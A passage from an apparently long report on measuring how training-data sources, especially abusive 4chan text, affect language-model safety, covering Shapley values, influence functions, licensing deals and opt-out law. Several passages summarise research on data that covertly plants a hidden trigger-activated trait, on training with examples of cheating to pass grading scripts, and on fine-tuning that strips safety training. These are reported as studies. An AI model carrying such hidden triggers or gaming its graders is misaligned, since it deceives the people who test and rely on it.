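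A developer can therefore train one model per source and calculate the scores for every combination. With nine sources, this means nine training runs instead of 511. Real training is imperfect, so the researchers also trained some combinations directly, using four model families and several source orders. The calculated scores differed from the trained models' scores by no more than twice the variation between repeated runs, and changing the source order changed the scores by no more than that.

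They then valued nine preference sources with three reward models and got broadly similar results. Two collections of chat data stood out under one reward model, while most sources derived from an older instruction collection contributed little under any of the three.

Abusive posts could enter such a game as the rejected replies in preference pairs. But the method can't value a forum used in pretraining, because all the combinations must start from the same pretrained model. It also scores only complete replies that already exist, so a toxicity test that samples new text from every combination would still need a model trained on each one.

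*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) avoids training even one model per source. It measures how the probability of the target response changes when a neighbouring preference record is added to the prompt. This method can find contradictory or unhelpful records with little compute. But putting an abusive post in a prompt is very different from training on billions of words of abuse, so the method seems unlikely to detect the benefit that Li and colleagues reported.

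### The order of training

Shapley values don't account for the order in which a model sees its training text, and that order strongly affected refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The values therefore apply only to the training schedule used to calculate them.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define a leave-one-out value that depends on timing. It measures how the final model would change if a text were missing from the step where the model saw it, with every later step kept the same. The same text can therefore have different values early and late in training. A text usually matters less if the model sees many similar texts afterwards, because it can learn the same thing from them.

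For Pythia-410M, influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and rose again towards the end. Choosing better data during only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* found that difficult texts contributed most in the middle of training. The two studies measure influence differently, so their results needn't agree, but neither supports giving a forum the same value at every position in training.

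Unlike In-Run Data Shapley, the timed leave-one-out value accounts for a text's effect through later training steps. It could in principle include a forum post's effect on DPO, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on pretraining.

### Harmless data that activates harmful data

Some data has almost no effect until other data is added. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to speak German had written the lists in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time but still answered everyone else in English.

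Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provide a contrast. In the first set, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so nothing in that set links the hidden trait to the name rather than the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without the name or the trait. Replacing these lists with general instruction data removed the effect, as did removing the names. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the full mixture also produced no German.

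A Shapley calculation would give each set of lists a value of 36 percentage points for the German replies, because neither set produces them alone. If the hidden trait were dangerous, the harmless lists would get half of the blame. This split is a fair description of the cause but a poor basis for deciding who was at fault.

The researchers found a similar effect with a more worrying trait. They fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that explicitly asked the model to pass the grading script. Given that instruction, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only a fifth of the training examples showed cheating and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%, so a developer who tested the cheating examples alone would have underestimated their effect.

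These experiments used fine-tuning and small models, and Clarke and colleagues built the harmful data deliberately. With enough of that data, one model learned the hidden trait without any ordinary lists. Nobody knows how often such combinations occur in web text. Still, a toxic source may be harmless in one corpus and harmful in another that differs only in its clean text, so its Shapley value may not carry over to a new corpus.

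### Splitting and copying a source

The formula treats each source as a single player, but an owner can change the number of players. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example in which two sellers offer identical data and each receive half of the payment. If one seller lists a second copy, there are three identical players and that seller receives two thirds, even though the extra copy does not improve the model.

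*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that an owner never loses by copying data in this way if copies are redundant and each player adds less as the group grows. In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), two parties supplied images of handwritten digits. As one party added copies of its images, its combined Shapley value rose and the other party's fell.

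Toxic text can violate the condition behind that proof, because it contributes more when steering is already present. Suppose the owner of the 4chan text lists identical copies as separate players, steering is also a player, and extra copies don't change the model. The owner's total value is 5.98 with one copy, 1.28 with two, and −1.06 with three. It falls because more copies make it more likely that at least one arrives before steering and is assigned the raw model's toxicity.

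Conversely, the developer could raise the 4chan text's value from 5.98 to 10.67 by counting two interchangeable steering methods as separate players, because at least one of them would more often be added before the text. Neither change would affect the finished model.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, use the term "shell company attack" for splitting a dataset among several identities to increase its total value. They propose a group value that resists this. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) considers a wider range of tricks, including near-duplicates and synthetic variants. Scoring data by its variety instead of its quantity can remove the reward for exact copies, but not for paraphrases or simple splits.

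Web text can cause the same problem without any dishonesty. One forum post may appear on the original site, in an archive and as a quotation on another forum. Before calculating Shapley values, a developer has to decide whether these copies count as one source or three, and for toxic text that decision can change the sign of the text's value.

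## How far can these scores be trusted?

Retraining is the only direct check on an influence score or an estimated Shapley value, and few researchers have done it for language models. An early assessment in 2024 was mostly negative. Tests from autumn 2026 had better results, especially for grammar as opposed to facts. None of them covered the effect of pretraining text on safety after post-training, so any confidence in the scores for that use has to come from related tasks.

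### An early negative result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7b, a model with seven billion parameters, on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. This undid the model's safety training, and it complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with under 1% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone. The researchers then checked how often the training example with the top score for a harmful reply was itself harmful.

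| Share of harmful examples | Three influence methods | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% to 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% to 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% to 7.3% | 97.7% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, the influence methods did worse than picking an example at random. One of them traced instructions for insider trading to an example about recycling paper. Simply comparing the model's activations on the output with its activations on each training example worked almost every time.

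Part of the failure came from the approximations. The methods tested added so much damping, relative to the Hessian, that they did little more than compare gradients. The test did not include EK-FAC. More basically, Li, Zhao and colleagues doubt that parameter changes can reveal influence, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only one of them changed the model's safety. This objection seems weaker, because the influence formula also depends on the direction of the change.

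The test also favoured methods that find examples resembling the reply, since it counted an example as influential if it and the reply were both harmful. Comparing activations did poorly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, which worded its test questions differently from the training documents. Comparing activations would probably also fail to link a polite reply to a 4chan post.

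### Retraining with text removed

*Under the Influence* used a stricter test. The researchers removed all the sentences they could find that contained a particular grammatical feature or fact, then trained a second model without them. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, and checked whether the ten most influential sentences for each question came from the removed set. They used GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

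The best result was 86%, for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the result was only 30%, while a simple word search found the right sentences every time. Results for facts were also poor, at 35% or less. In one model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the sentences ranked most influential for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connected, such as Paris but not France. Some of these sentences may have helped the model. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", whose high scores the researchers attribute to a step that adjusts for the size of each text's gradient.

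The researchers ranked sentences by how much more they supported a correct sentence than an incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical features, scores for the correct sentence alone were not enough. A safety test could likewise subtract a text's influence on compliance from its influence on refusal.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained models without the text that the scores had picked out. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Then they trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed.

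Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of starting parameters. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon typically lowered accuracy on another by only 0.3 points, so the sentences weren't just generally useful. Where the researchers could make the comparison, removing influential indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of direct examples.

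This is encouraging for the study of toxic text because it shows influence functions can find useful text that doesn't contain the behaviour itself. But Dai and colleagues caution that the scores may not predict the size of an effect. The scores could help a developer choose which text to investigate, but they would be a poor basis for setting a payment. Grammar may also be an easier case than safety, since influence scores for refusal did badly in a similar deletion test in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*.

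### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The four families of methods compare texts by their gradients, by the model's internal states, by a separate model's representation of their meaning, or by the words they share. Rankings from different families had little in common, so the methods do not all measure the same thing.

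The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it passed 65% only for word overlap and the separate models of meaning. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the test fits a new weight for each query and the weight can be negative. Two methods that ranked every document in opposite orders would therefore count as perfectly predictable, even though the difference would matter a great deal to a forum owner who expects to be paid.

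Methods from three of the families often placed refusals of harmful requests close to statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date. A safety researcher looking for the training text that led to a refusal could therefore find text that has nothing to do with harm.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A forum owner could report whichever of the 12 rankings put the forum highest, and a developer could report the one that put it lowest. Agreeing on the method and the safety test before anyone calculates a score would make this harder. It wouldn't show that the chosen method was right, and the study didn't test this either.

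### Errors in the calculation

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each shortcut in approximating the Hessian worsens the scores. They used networks small enough for an exact calculation, trained them on images of handwritten digits, and retrained about 5,000 times per setting to learn the true effect of removing groups of images. Better approximations consistently gave better scores.

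The shortcut with the largest numerical error did not always reduce the quality of the scores most. In an eight-layer network after long training, ignoring interactions between layers, as EK-FAC does, caused 8% of the total error in the Hessian but 47% of the loss in score quality. The loss from this shortcut was larger in deeper networks, which is a concern for language models because even the small Olmo models have 24 layers.

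Methods that follow a text's effect through training avoid some of these problems but often assume the wrong optimiser. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with the measured effect of leaving one text out of one training step. For GPT-2, replacing the formula for plain gradient descent with one for AdamW, the optimiser used in training, raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

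In small image networks, Deng and colleagues found that the remaining error grew with the number of training steps after a training example. This matters for the 4chan question because the rest of pretraining and all of post-training come after the model trains on a forum post, so the scores may be least accurate for this kind of influence.

### Redundant text

Web text often repeats the same facts, which makes attribution less accurate. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested this by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. When only one document stated each fact, a gradient method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. For EK-FAC, another attribution method, the share fell from 70% to 45%.

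One reason is that a model learns little from a word it can already predict. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, then

gradient of the ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

When a model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds loss, −log(p / (1 − p)), so the token that states the fact hardly affects the document's score. Averaging over the other tokens dilutes its effect further. The researchers switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one difficult setting, this raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. Nobody appears to have tried these changes on toxic text, where thousands of posts may repeat the same few slurs.

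Better scores for single documents still don't give the value of a group. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes clusters of texts in which removing one text changes little but removing the whole cluster changes a lot. In its experiments, adding up the individual scores usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, though the sums correlated fairly well with the actual effects.

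Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of texts:

effect of removing a group = sum of individual effects + ½ × sum of pair interactions

Suppose a forum contains 100 similar posts that make a model easier to correct. Removing one post raises toxicity after correction by 0.01 points, and each pair has an interaction of 0.001. The individual effects add up to 1 point. The interactions add half their sum over all 100 × 100 pairs, counting each post with itself, which is another 5 points. Removing the whole forum raises toxicity by 6 points, six times the sum of the individual effects.

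In tests on small classifiers, this correction matched the results of retraining much better than simple sums did. Heo and colleagues also used it to choose fine-tuning data for a model with eight billion parameters, and it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. They haven't tested whether it predicts the effect of removing a whole source from a language model's pretraining data.

### Random variation between runs

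Even retraining gives a noisy answer, because chance affects every run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs of a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Before correction, the loss of the 10% 4chan model was 0.02 higher than that of the clean one. If the Olmo models varied as much, comparing two runs of each would give a standard error of about 0.008. The 0.02 gap would then probably be real, but a gap of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Toxicity may vary more or less between runs than loss does.

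Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how a text changes the whole range of outcomes across training runs. Suppose a model scores 20 for toxicity in every run without a certain forum, and either 10 or 30 with it, equally often. The forum doesn't change the average, but a company that can afford only one training run would want to know that including it could raise the score to 30. The researchers also show that influence functions can be derived from this approach without the usual assumption that the loss has a simple bowl shape, which gives the scores a firmer theoretical basis than the standard derivation.

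Methods also differ in how they treat chance in training. *Position* (2026), an essay on training dynamics, distinguishes methods that explain one particular run from those that estimate what would happen if the developer shuffled the data and trained again. The very accurate predictions of Ilyas and Engstrom are for one particular run. That may suit someone dividing credit for an existing model, but a developer choosing data for the next model needs to know what usually happens.

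### Small models as stand-ins

Researchers often measure how data affects a small model and assume it would affect a large one similarly. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives some support for this. It trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same range of datasets, and their losses were highly correlated even though the small model used 175 times less computation. The correlation's strength depended on the test and on the size of the small model.

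Models that share a pattern in loss may not share one in safety. Scores for bad advice transferred only partly between models, and the K2 Team found that small trials could mislead even about capability. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, safety text helped less when models had already trained on more tokens. A ranking of sources by safety value therefore needs checking at more than one model size and training length.

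### A more convincing test

A stronger version of the 4chan experiment would need the same amount of training text for every model, a neutral replacement for the abusive posts and more repeated runs. Each model could train on the 20.1 billion tokens of C4 plus about 5 billion tokens of forum posts, with only the share from 4chan varying. The remaining posts would be polite but similar in length and informality.

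| 4chan share of all text | C4, billion tokens | 4chan, billion tokens | Polite posts, billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 20.1 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 20.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 20.1 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 20.1 | 5.0 | 0 |

Five doses with three random seeds each make 15 pretraining runs. Applying supervised fine-tuning, DPO and steering separately to each model gives 45 finished models. Each needs a capability score and a safety score, with separate figures for how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests. The researchers would also have to try several strengths of each correction to compare models at equal capability. Testing the 45 models again after harmless fine-tuning would show how well their safety lasts.

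Each 4chan run took Li and colleagues under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or at most 192 chip-hours. Fifteen runs would take at most 2,880 chip-hours, about half of what Dai and colleagues used for their grammar study. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour, pretraining would cost roughly $6,000 to $12,000, not including post-training and testing.

Three seeds may be too few. If a dose had no effect, each run in a pair would be equally likely to score better, so the 4chan model would score better in all three pairs by chance one time in eight. With five seeds, as in the grammar study, this would happen one time in 32. Five seeds would require 25 pretraining runs and up to 4,800 chip-hours. Even then, an advantage as small as the one after supervised fine-tuning would be hard to confirm unless repeated runs gave very similar scores.

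This design still wouldn't show whether the share or the amount of toxic text matters. To test that, the researchers could train a model on twice as much text, about 50 billion tokens, and make 5% of it 4chan text. This model would have the same share of 4chan text as the 5% model above and the same amount as the 10% model. They would also need a clean model trained on the same number of tokens for comparison. With three seeds for each model, the six runs would take about 2,300 chip-hours.

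The dose experiment would measure the value of one source directly. It could also test influence scores without more pretraining, because scores calculated at one dose should predict the change at the next. Testing a ranking requires several sources. Researchers could score eight forums in advance, retrain with each one replaced by neutral text, and compare the predicted order with the actual one. With three seeds, the eight replacements and the original mixture would take 27 runs, or up to 5,184 chip-hours. Researchers should also rank the forums with a toxicity classifier and a simple word search. If either predicted the results as well as the influence scores did, there would be little reason to calculate the scores.

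Testing large models would take much more computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model seven times as large, trained on seven times as much text, would need about 49 times as much computation, or some 140,000 chip-hours for the 15 runs. Repeating only the 0% and 10% doses at that size would take about 56,000 chip-hours.

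## What would these measurements change in a licensing deal?

A developer and a rights holder can agree on a price without measuring how the text affects a model, and publicly known deals seem to work this way. None appears to put a price on the text's contribution to safety. A trustworthy score for that contribution could change who gets paid and how much, but it would probably have little effect on the price of objectionable text, because buyers can often get the same benefit elsewhere.

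### What developers pay for now

Reddit is a listed company and has to report its income, so its deals are easier to follow than most. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) describes two of them. In February 2024, Google agreed to pay $60 million a year for real-time access to posts. OpenAI signed a similar deal a few months later, for an estimated $70 million a year.

Reddit includes licensing income in "other revenue", which came to $140.0 million in 2025, or 6.4% of total revenue, according to *3. Revenue* (2026), a note in its annual report. This category has kept growing in 2026, from $39 million in the first quarter (The Next Web, *Reddit Q1 revenue jumps 69% to $663m, and shares rally 9%*) to $43 million in the second (Reddit, 2026, July earnings call) and $48 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*).

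Most of the revenue Reddit already has under contract runs out soon. At the end of 2025, it had $143.7 million still to come from long contracts, mainly content licences, and expected to book $118.9 million of this in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027. When analysts asked about renewals in July, chief executive Steve Huffman gave no date and said "the range of outcomes is wide". Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) had reported a few days earlier that the company was debating whether to renew the Google deal. Investors had hoped for a new agreement, and the shares fell 21% in a day when none came, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

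Traffic to Reddit may matter more than the fee in these negotiations. Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter, so losing 6% of that would cost it more than all its other revenue brings in. Search engines that answer questions from Reddit posts can keep visitors away, and Rijo quotes a company warning that daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage by the end of the year. The Straits Times reports that executives therefore want chatbots to credit Reddit and send people to the site. The company is also testing a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, partly to stop AI companies from scraping it (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*).

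The product has also shifted from training rights towards live access. On the July call, Huffman listed four uses of Reddit posts: training, post-training, grounding (giving a model current text to base its answer on) and search. Grounding and search need a constant supply of new posts, and users had added about a billion posts and comments since the previous quarter. But neither use offers the kind of safety benefit that Li and colleagues found from training on 4chan posts, because text supplied to a model while it answers a question doesn't change the model's parameters.

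Some sellers charge for use instead of charging a flat fee. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes a service from the internet company Cloudflare that bills AI companies each time they crawl a page. Reddit has backed a clearing house that lets publishers set their own payment terms and is modelled on the societies that collect music royalties. No major AI company had agreed to honour those terms when the Columbia Journalism Review wrote about them in October 2025.

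For its next deal with Google, Reddit has suggested a price that rises as its posts become more vital to AI answers, CJR also reports. Of these arrangements, this comes closest to payment by contribution. But a post's importance to answers is not the same as its effect in training. If an abusive post made preference training work better, a chatbot's citations would not show that benefit. The buyer might also filter out the abusive posts after licensing them, and would then be paying the owner for text that never reached the model.

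### Turning a score into a price

The simplest way to pay by contribution is a royalty like the one Jia and colleagues suggested. A developer would set aside a sum and divide it among the sources in proportion to their Shapley values. In the example with the 4chan text and weak steering, the text accounts for 5.98 of the 25.15 points of improvement, so its owner would get 24% of the money.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* proposes a price per token with a premium for quality:

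price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + β × score)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how much a high score adds to the payment per token. With β at 1, a source that scores 1 earns twice as much per token as a source that scores 0. A quarter of the score comes from the text's form, including how predictable its words are and whether its brackets match. The rest combines a leave-one-out value, an influence score and a Shapley value, all calculated on a small stand-in model.

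The method rescales each of these ingredients so that the best source in the pool gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A source's price therefore depends on which other sources are for sale. Suppose three sources have gains of 2, 3 and 4, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth source with a gain of −4 joins the pool, the score of the source with a gain of 2 rises from 0 to 0.75, although its text and its effect on the model have not changed.

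The evidence for the scores is thin. The researchers used a simple word-based classifier as the stand-in and trained it on 12 examples from each of three subjects. They then compared each method's ranking of the sources with the ranking by leave-one-out value. The influence scores had a correlation of −0.93 with that ranking, so they put the sources almost in reverse order. The correlation was −0.04 for the Shapley values and 0.48 for the combined score. It was 0.99 for the leave-one-out scores, but this only shows that the method is consistent with itself, because the reference came from the same classifier and scoring rule. With so little data, the test gives almost no evidence of how the methods would perform on a language model.

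The best source in each subject had a negative gain, meaning that the classifier did better without it. Under the pricing formula, its owner would still receive at least the base price. In one test, the combined score ranked the same source first even after the researchers duplicated noisy text. But the price still rises with the number of tokens, so owners could benefit from padding their archives. With β at 1, an owner who doubled an archive by copying it would be paid no less even if its score fell from 1 to 0.

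### What the forum text would be worth

The formula does not cover a source that improves safety but harms capability. Averaged over both orders, the 4chan text lowered ToxiGen toxicity by 5.98 points and raised the model's loss by 0.02. Even if it were free, the text would therefore be worth taking only for a buyer who would accept at least 0.0033 of extra loss for each point of toxicity removed.

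Weak steering raised the clean model's loss by about 0.006 per point of toxicity removed, and going from weak to medium steering raised it by about 0.011 per point. Both rates are worse than the forum text's break-even rate, so the text looks worth taking to a developer who already accepts steering. The break-even rate is rough because the published losses are rounded. The true increase in loss could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, which puts the rate between 0.0017 and 0.005. On RealToxicityPrompts, the text's Shapley value in the same game is negative, so no rate would make it worth taking.

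A contract would also have to define the contribution. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $10,000 for each point of toxicity that the forum text removes. The payments below are all calculated from the same models, and a negative payment means the owner would owe the buyer.

| Definition of the forum's contribution | Payment, ToxiGen | Payment, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both orders | $59,800 | −$51,000 |
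| Steering always applied | $200,500 | $47,400 |
| Forum text always comes first | −$81,000 | −$149,300 |

These sums leave out the lost capability. If the buyer thinks each extra 0.01 of loss does $20,000 of damage, the forum text costs $40,000 in lost capability, and the buyer should pay at most $19,800 under the first definition. At about $30,000 per 0.01, the text is worth nothing to the buyer.

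Lawyers for both sides would presumably argue much more over the definition than over the rate. A buyer who releases only corrected models has the most reason to treat the correction as always applied, and that definition also favors the forum most.

### Competition from other text

The value of more text of the same kind falls quickly. If four owners had interchangeable 4chan archives, the third archive would add almost nothing after preference training and the fourth would do harm. A buyer paying $10,000 per point of improvement would want two archives and might pay $5,700 for a third, so the owners would have reason to undercut one another. A Shapley royalty on all four archives would instead pay each owner $23,800, even though the buyer would be better off without one of the archives.

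Owners of toxic text may have nothing useful to sell to a developer with a large training corpus. If the amount of toxic text is what matters, the corpus probably contains enough by accident. If its share of the corpus matters, the developer might need about 1.5 trillion tokens of it, which is probably more than any single owner has. Reddit's entire archive holds 26 billion posts and comments, by the company's own count. Even if all of them were toxic, they would have to average about 58 tokens each to supply that much.

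Buyers also have substitutes, and the cheapest one limits what they will pay. Researchers have already published archives of 4chan posts. Rewritten web pages, synthetic stories about AI and synthetic educational text have each improved some measure of safety. The experiments did not test whether such text could replace forum posts in preference training, so the substitutes may not be perfect. But a high asking price would give developers a good reason to test them.

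Live conversation is much harder to replace, which helps explain why Reddit's negotiations have moved toward it. Apart from new slang and new targets, abuse from five years ago probably teaches a model to recognise abuse nearly as well as last week's does, but advice about a phone released last week has no older equivalent.

### Who can check the score

If payment depends on contribution, the owner has to trust a measurement that only the buyer can make. The buyer trains the model, picks the safety test and keeps the results. It also benefits from a low score, which reduces the payment, while the owner benefits from whichever attribution method scores the forum highest.

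*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* offers a partial remedy. As training proceeds, the developer records a digital fingerprint of the training data, the model's parameters and the test results. Each entry depends on the one before, so an altered result would no longer match the entries that follow it. This protects the record from later tampering, but it doesn't prove that the developer did the calculation correctly or chose a good test.

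An independent evaluator working to terms fixed in advance could do better, but testing is expensive. Comparing just two doses of 4chan text in models seven times the size of Li and colleagues' would cost about $112,000 to $224,000 in rented chips, which is more than most of the payments in the table. For a $60 million contract, the same test would cost less than half a percent of one year's fee, so payment based on measurement suits large sources much better than small ones. But most of the text on a large general forum is not abusive, and testing the abusive part separately would mean paying for more training runs.

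### Paying for abuse

People already write for AI systems when they can profit from it. CJR reports that brands have flooded some Reddit threads with AI-generated posts to make themselves more visible. A royalty on toxic text would give forum owners a similar reason to produce it. They could have a language model write insults, or they could relax their moderation and encourage their worst users, which would harm the people those users abuse.

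The contract could limit payment to posts written before a fixed date, which would remove most of this incentive. That works for an archive but not for live access, where the buyer is paying for new posts. Paying for toxic text only up to the useful dose would also help, though the owner would still gain by supplying abuse up to that amount. A flat fee by volume has a milder version of the problem, because it gives the owner a reason to host more text of any kind but no particular reason to host hateful text.

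### Should a harmful source owe money?

If owners are paid for data that makes a model safer, it may seem fair to charge owners whose data makes it less safe, and Shapley values seem to require this. Suppose three sources have values of 6, 4 and −2, for a total gain of 8, and the developer pays $1,000 per unit of gain. The first two owners are together due $10,000, but the gain is worth only $8,000. The missing $2,000 has to come from the third owner, from the developer, or from the first two owners, who would then get $4,800 and $3,200.

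When text has a negative value, the developer should normally bear the loss, because it chose the text, could have tested it, and can leave it out next time. It would make no sense to bill an owner whose pages the developer scraped without asking. A negative value can also have little to do with the text itself. The fourth of four identical archives can get one even though it is no worse than the first, and the harmless number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would have been assigned half of the blame for a trait hidden in someone else's data.

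An owner who deliberately hides poisoned text in an archive, or lies about what it contains, has broken a promise, and ordinary damages can deal with that. Those damages depend on what the owner knew and did, which a Shapley value doesn't measure. For all other owners, a royalty floor of zero seems right. It makes royalties slightly more expensive for developers, but it also gives them a reason to check what they are buying.

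### Who should receive the money

The platform is the easiest party to pay because it holds the archive and can sign a contract. It also bears the cost of hosting and moderation, but its users wrote the posts. If Reddit had divided all of its other revenue for 2025 equally among its 26 billion posts and comments, someone who had written a thousand of them would have received about $5. Payments based on contribution scores could be larger, but those scores are least reliable for single texts. Most people post anonymously on 4chan, so there is usually no identifiable author to pay.

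Paying people for abuse they wrote also seems wrong, even where it is possible. A post that threatens someone may later help a model to recognise threats, but its author did nothing to earn that benefit. In many legal systems, people may not profit from their own wrongdoing, and the same principle could apply here. It would not cover everyone whose writing a filter flags. Someone who quotes a slur to answer it has a much better claim to payment than the person who used it first.

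The people whom the abuse targets have a moral claim, since others now profit from the harm they bore, but it is hard to turn that claim into a payment. A post attacking an ethnic group has millions of potential claimants and no agreed representative. A regular income from abuse would also give the group's representatives a conflict of interest whenever someone proposed to reduce the abuse, and compensation might make it look as if the group had permitted it.

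The money would be better spent paying people for work that makes the text useful. Volunteer moderators on Reddit decide which posts break their communities' rules, and those decisions amount to labels for training a model to tell abuse from argument. Members of targeted groups could earn fees for rating outputs and designing tests, especially since toxicity classifiers often misclassify the names of groups as insults. These payments wouldn't depend on how much abuse exists or need an influence score to justify them.

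### Contribution or consent

The case for payment by contribution is strongest where current prices reflect bargaining power. Reddit has lawyers, a large audience and the ability to close its site, while a small forum with equally useful text may get nothing. Paying for measured contribution could correct this, and would also stop developers from paying for text that adds little. Separate scores for safety and capability would show safety benefits that exam results miss.

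Consent-based or flat payment has a different justification, which is that authors may object to a company using their work whether or not it improves a model. A low score shouldn't weaken that objection. A flat fee is also predictable, cheap to administer and hard to manipulate once both sides have signed. Its main fault is overpaying for useless text and underpaying for the rare source that matters a great deal.

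For now, the flat fee is the better basis for a contract. The two tests in the table lead to opposite conclusions about whether the forum should be paid at all, and no independent party has yet checked such a score on a commercial model. A developer could still use the measurements privately before negotiating, to decide whether an archive is worth buying. If it wants the owner to cooperate in a proper retraining experiment, it can pay a fixed sum for that, regardless of the result.

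## What happens to safety when owners opt out?

Owners who don't want to sell their text for AI training can try to keep it out. Each owner usually decides alone and for commercial reasons, and nobody checks how these decisions affect model safety. So far, opt-outs have probably changed the share of objectionable text in training data very little. The effect on safety could be much larger if many similar sites opted out at once.

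### The right to refuse

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, quoted in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), lets developers copy "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns and similar information. Rights holders can opt out, because the permission does not apply if they have "expressly reserved" this use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means.

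It was unclear whether the exception covers the training of language models. On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's highest court as an Advocate General, concluded in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google that it generally does. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that he thought the questions about training were hypothetical and answered them only for completeness. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Under the opinion, developers may not gather text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026).

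Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations. But the EU has no agreed standard for a valid reservation, as Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?*. German law requires a machine-readable form, while Slovak law doesn't specify a form. An Amsterdam court found that it wasn't enough for a site to exclude only certain AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages). The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted formats last winter but had not published one by October. Germany's top civil court is due to rule on December 17 in a photographer's case about an image dataset for AI training, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

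The UK has a narrower exception that covers text and data analysis only for non-commercial research. A company that copies text in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs permission, so owners don't need to opt out. The UK's best-known opt-out applies to search. In June 2026, the competition authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI search features without losing their place in ordinary results. Google opened the setting to websites worldwide on August 31 (Liu, 2026, *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*).

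US copyright law has no equivalent reservation. Developers there rely on fair use, a defence that courts judge case by case, weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

### How a website says no

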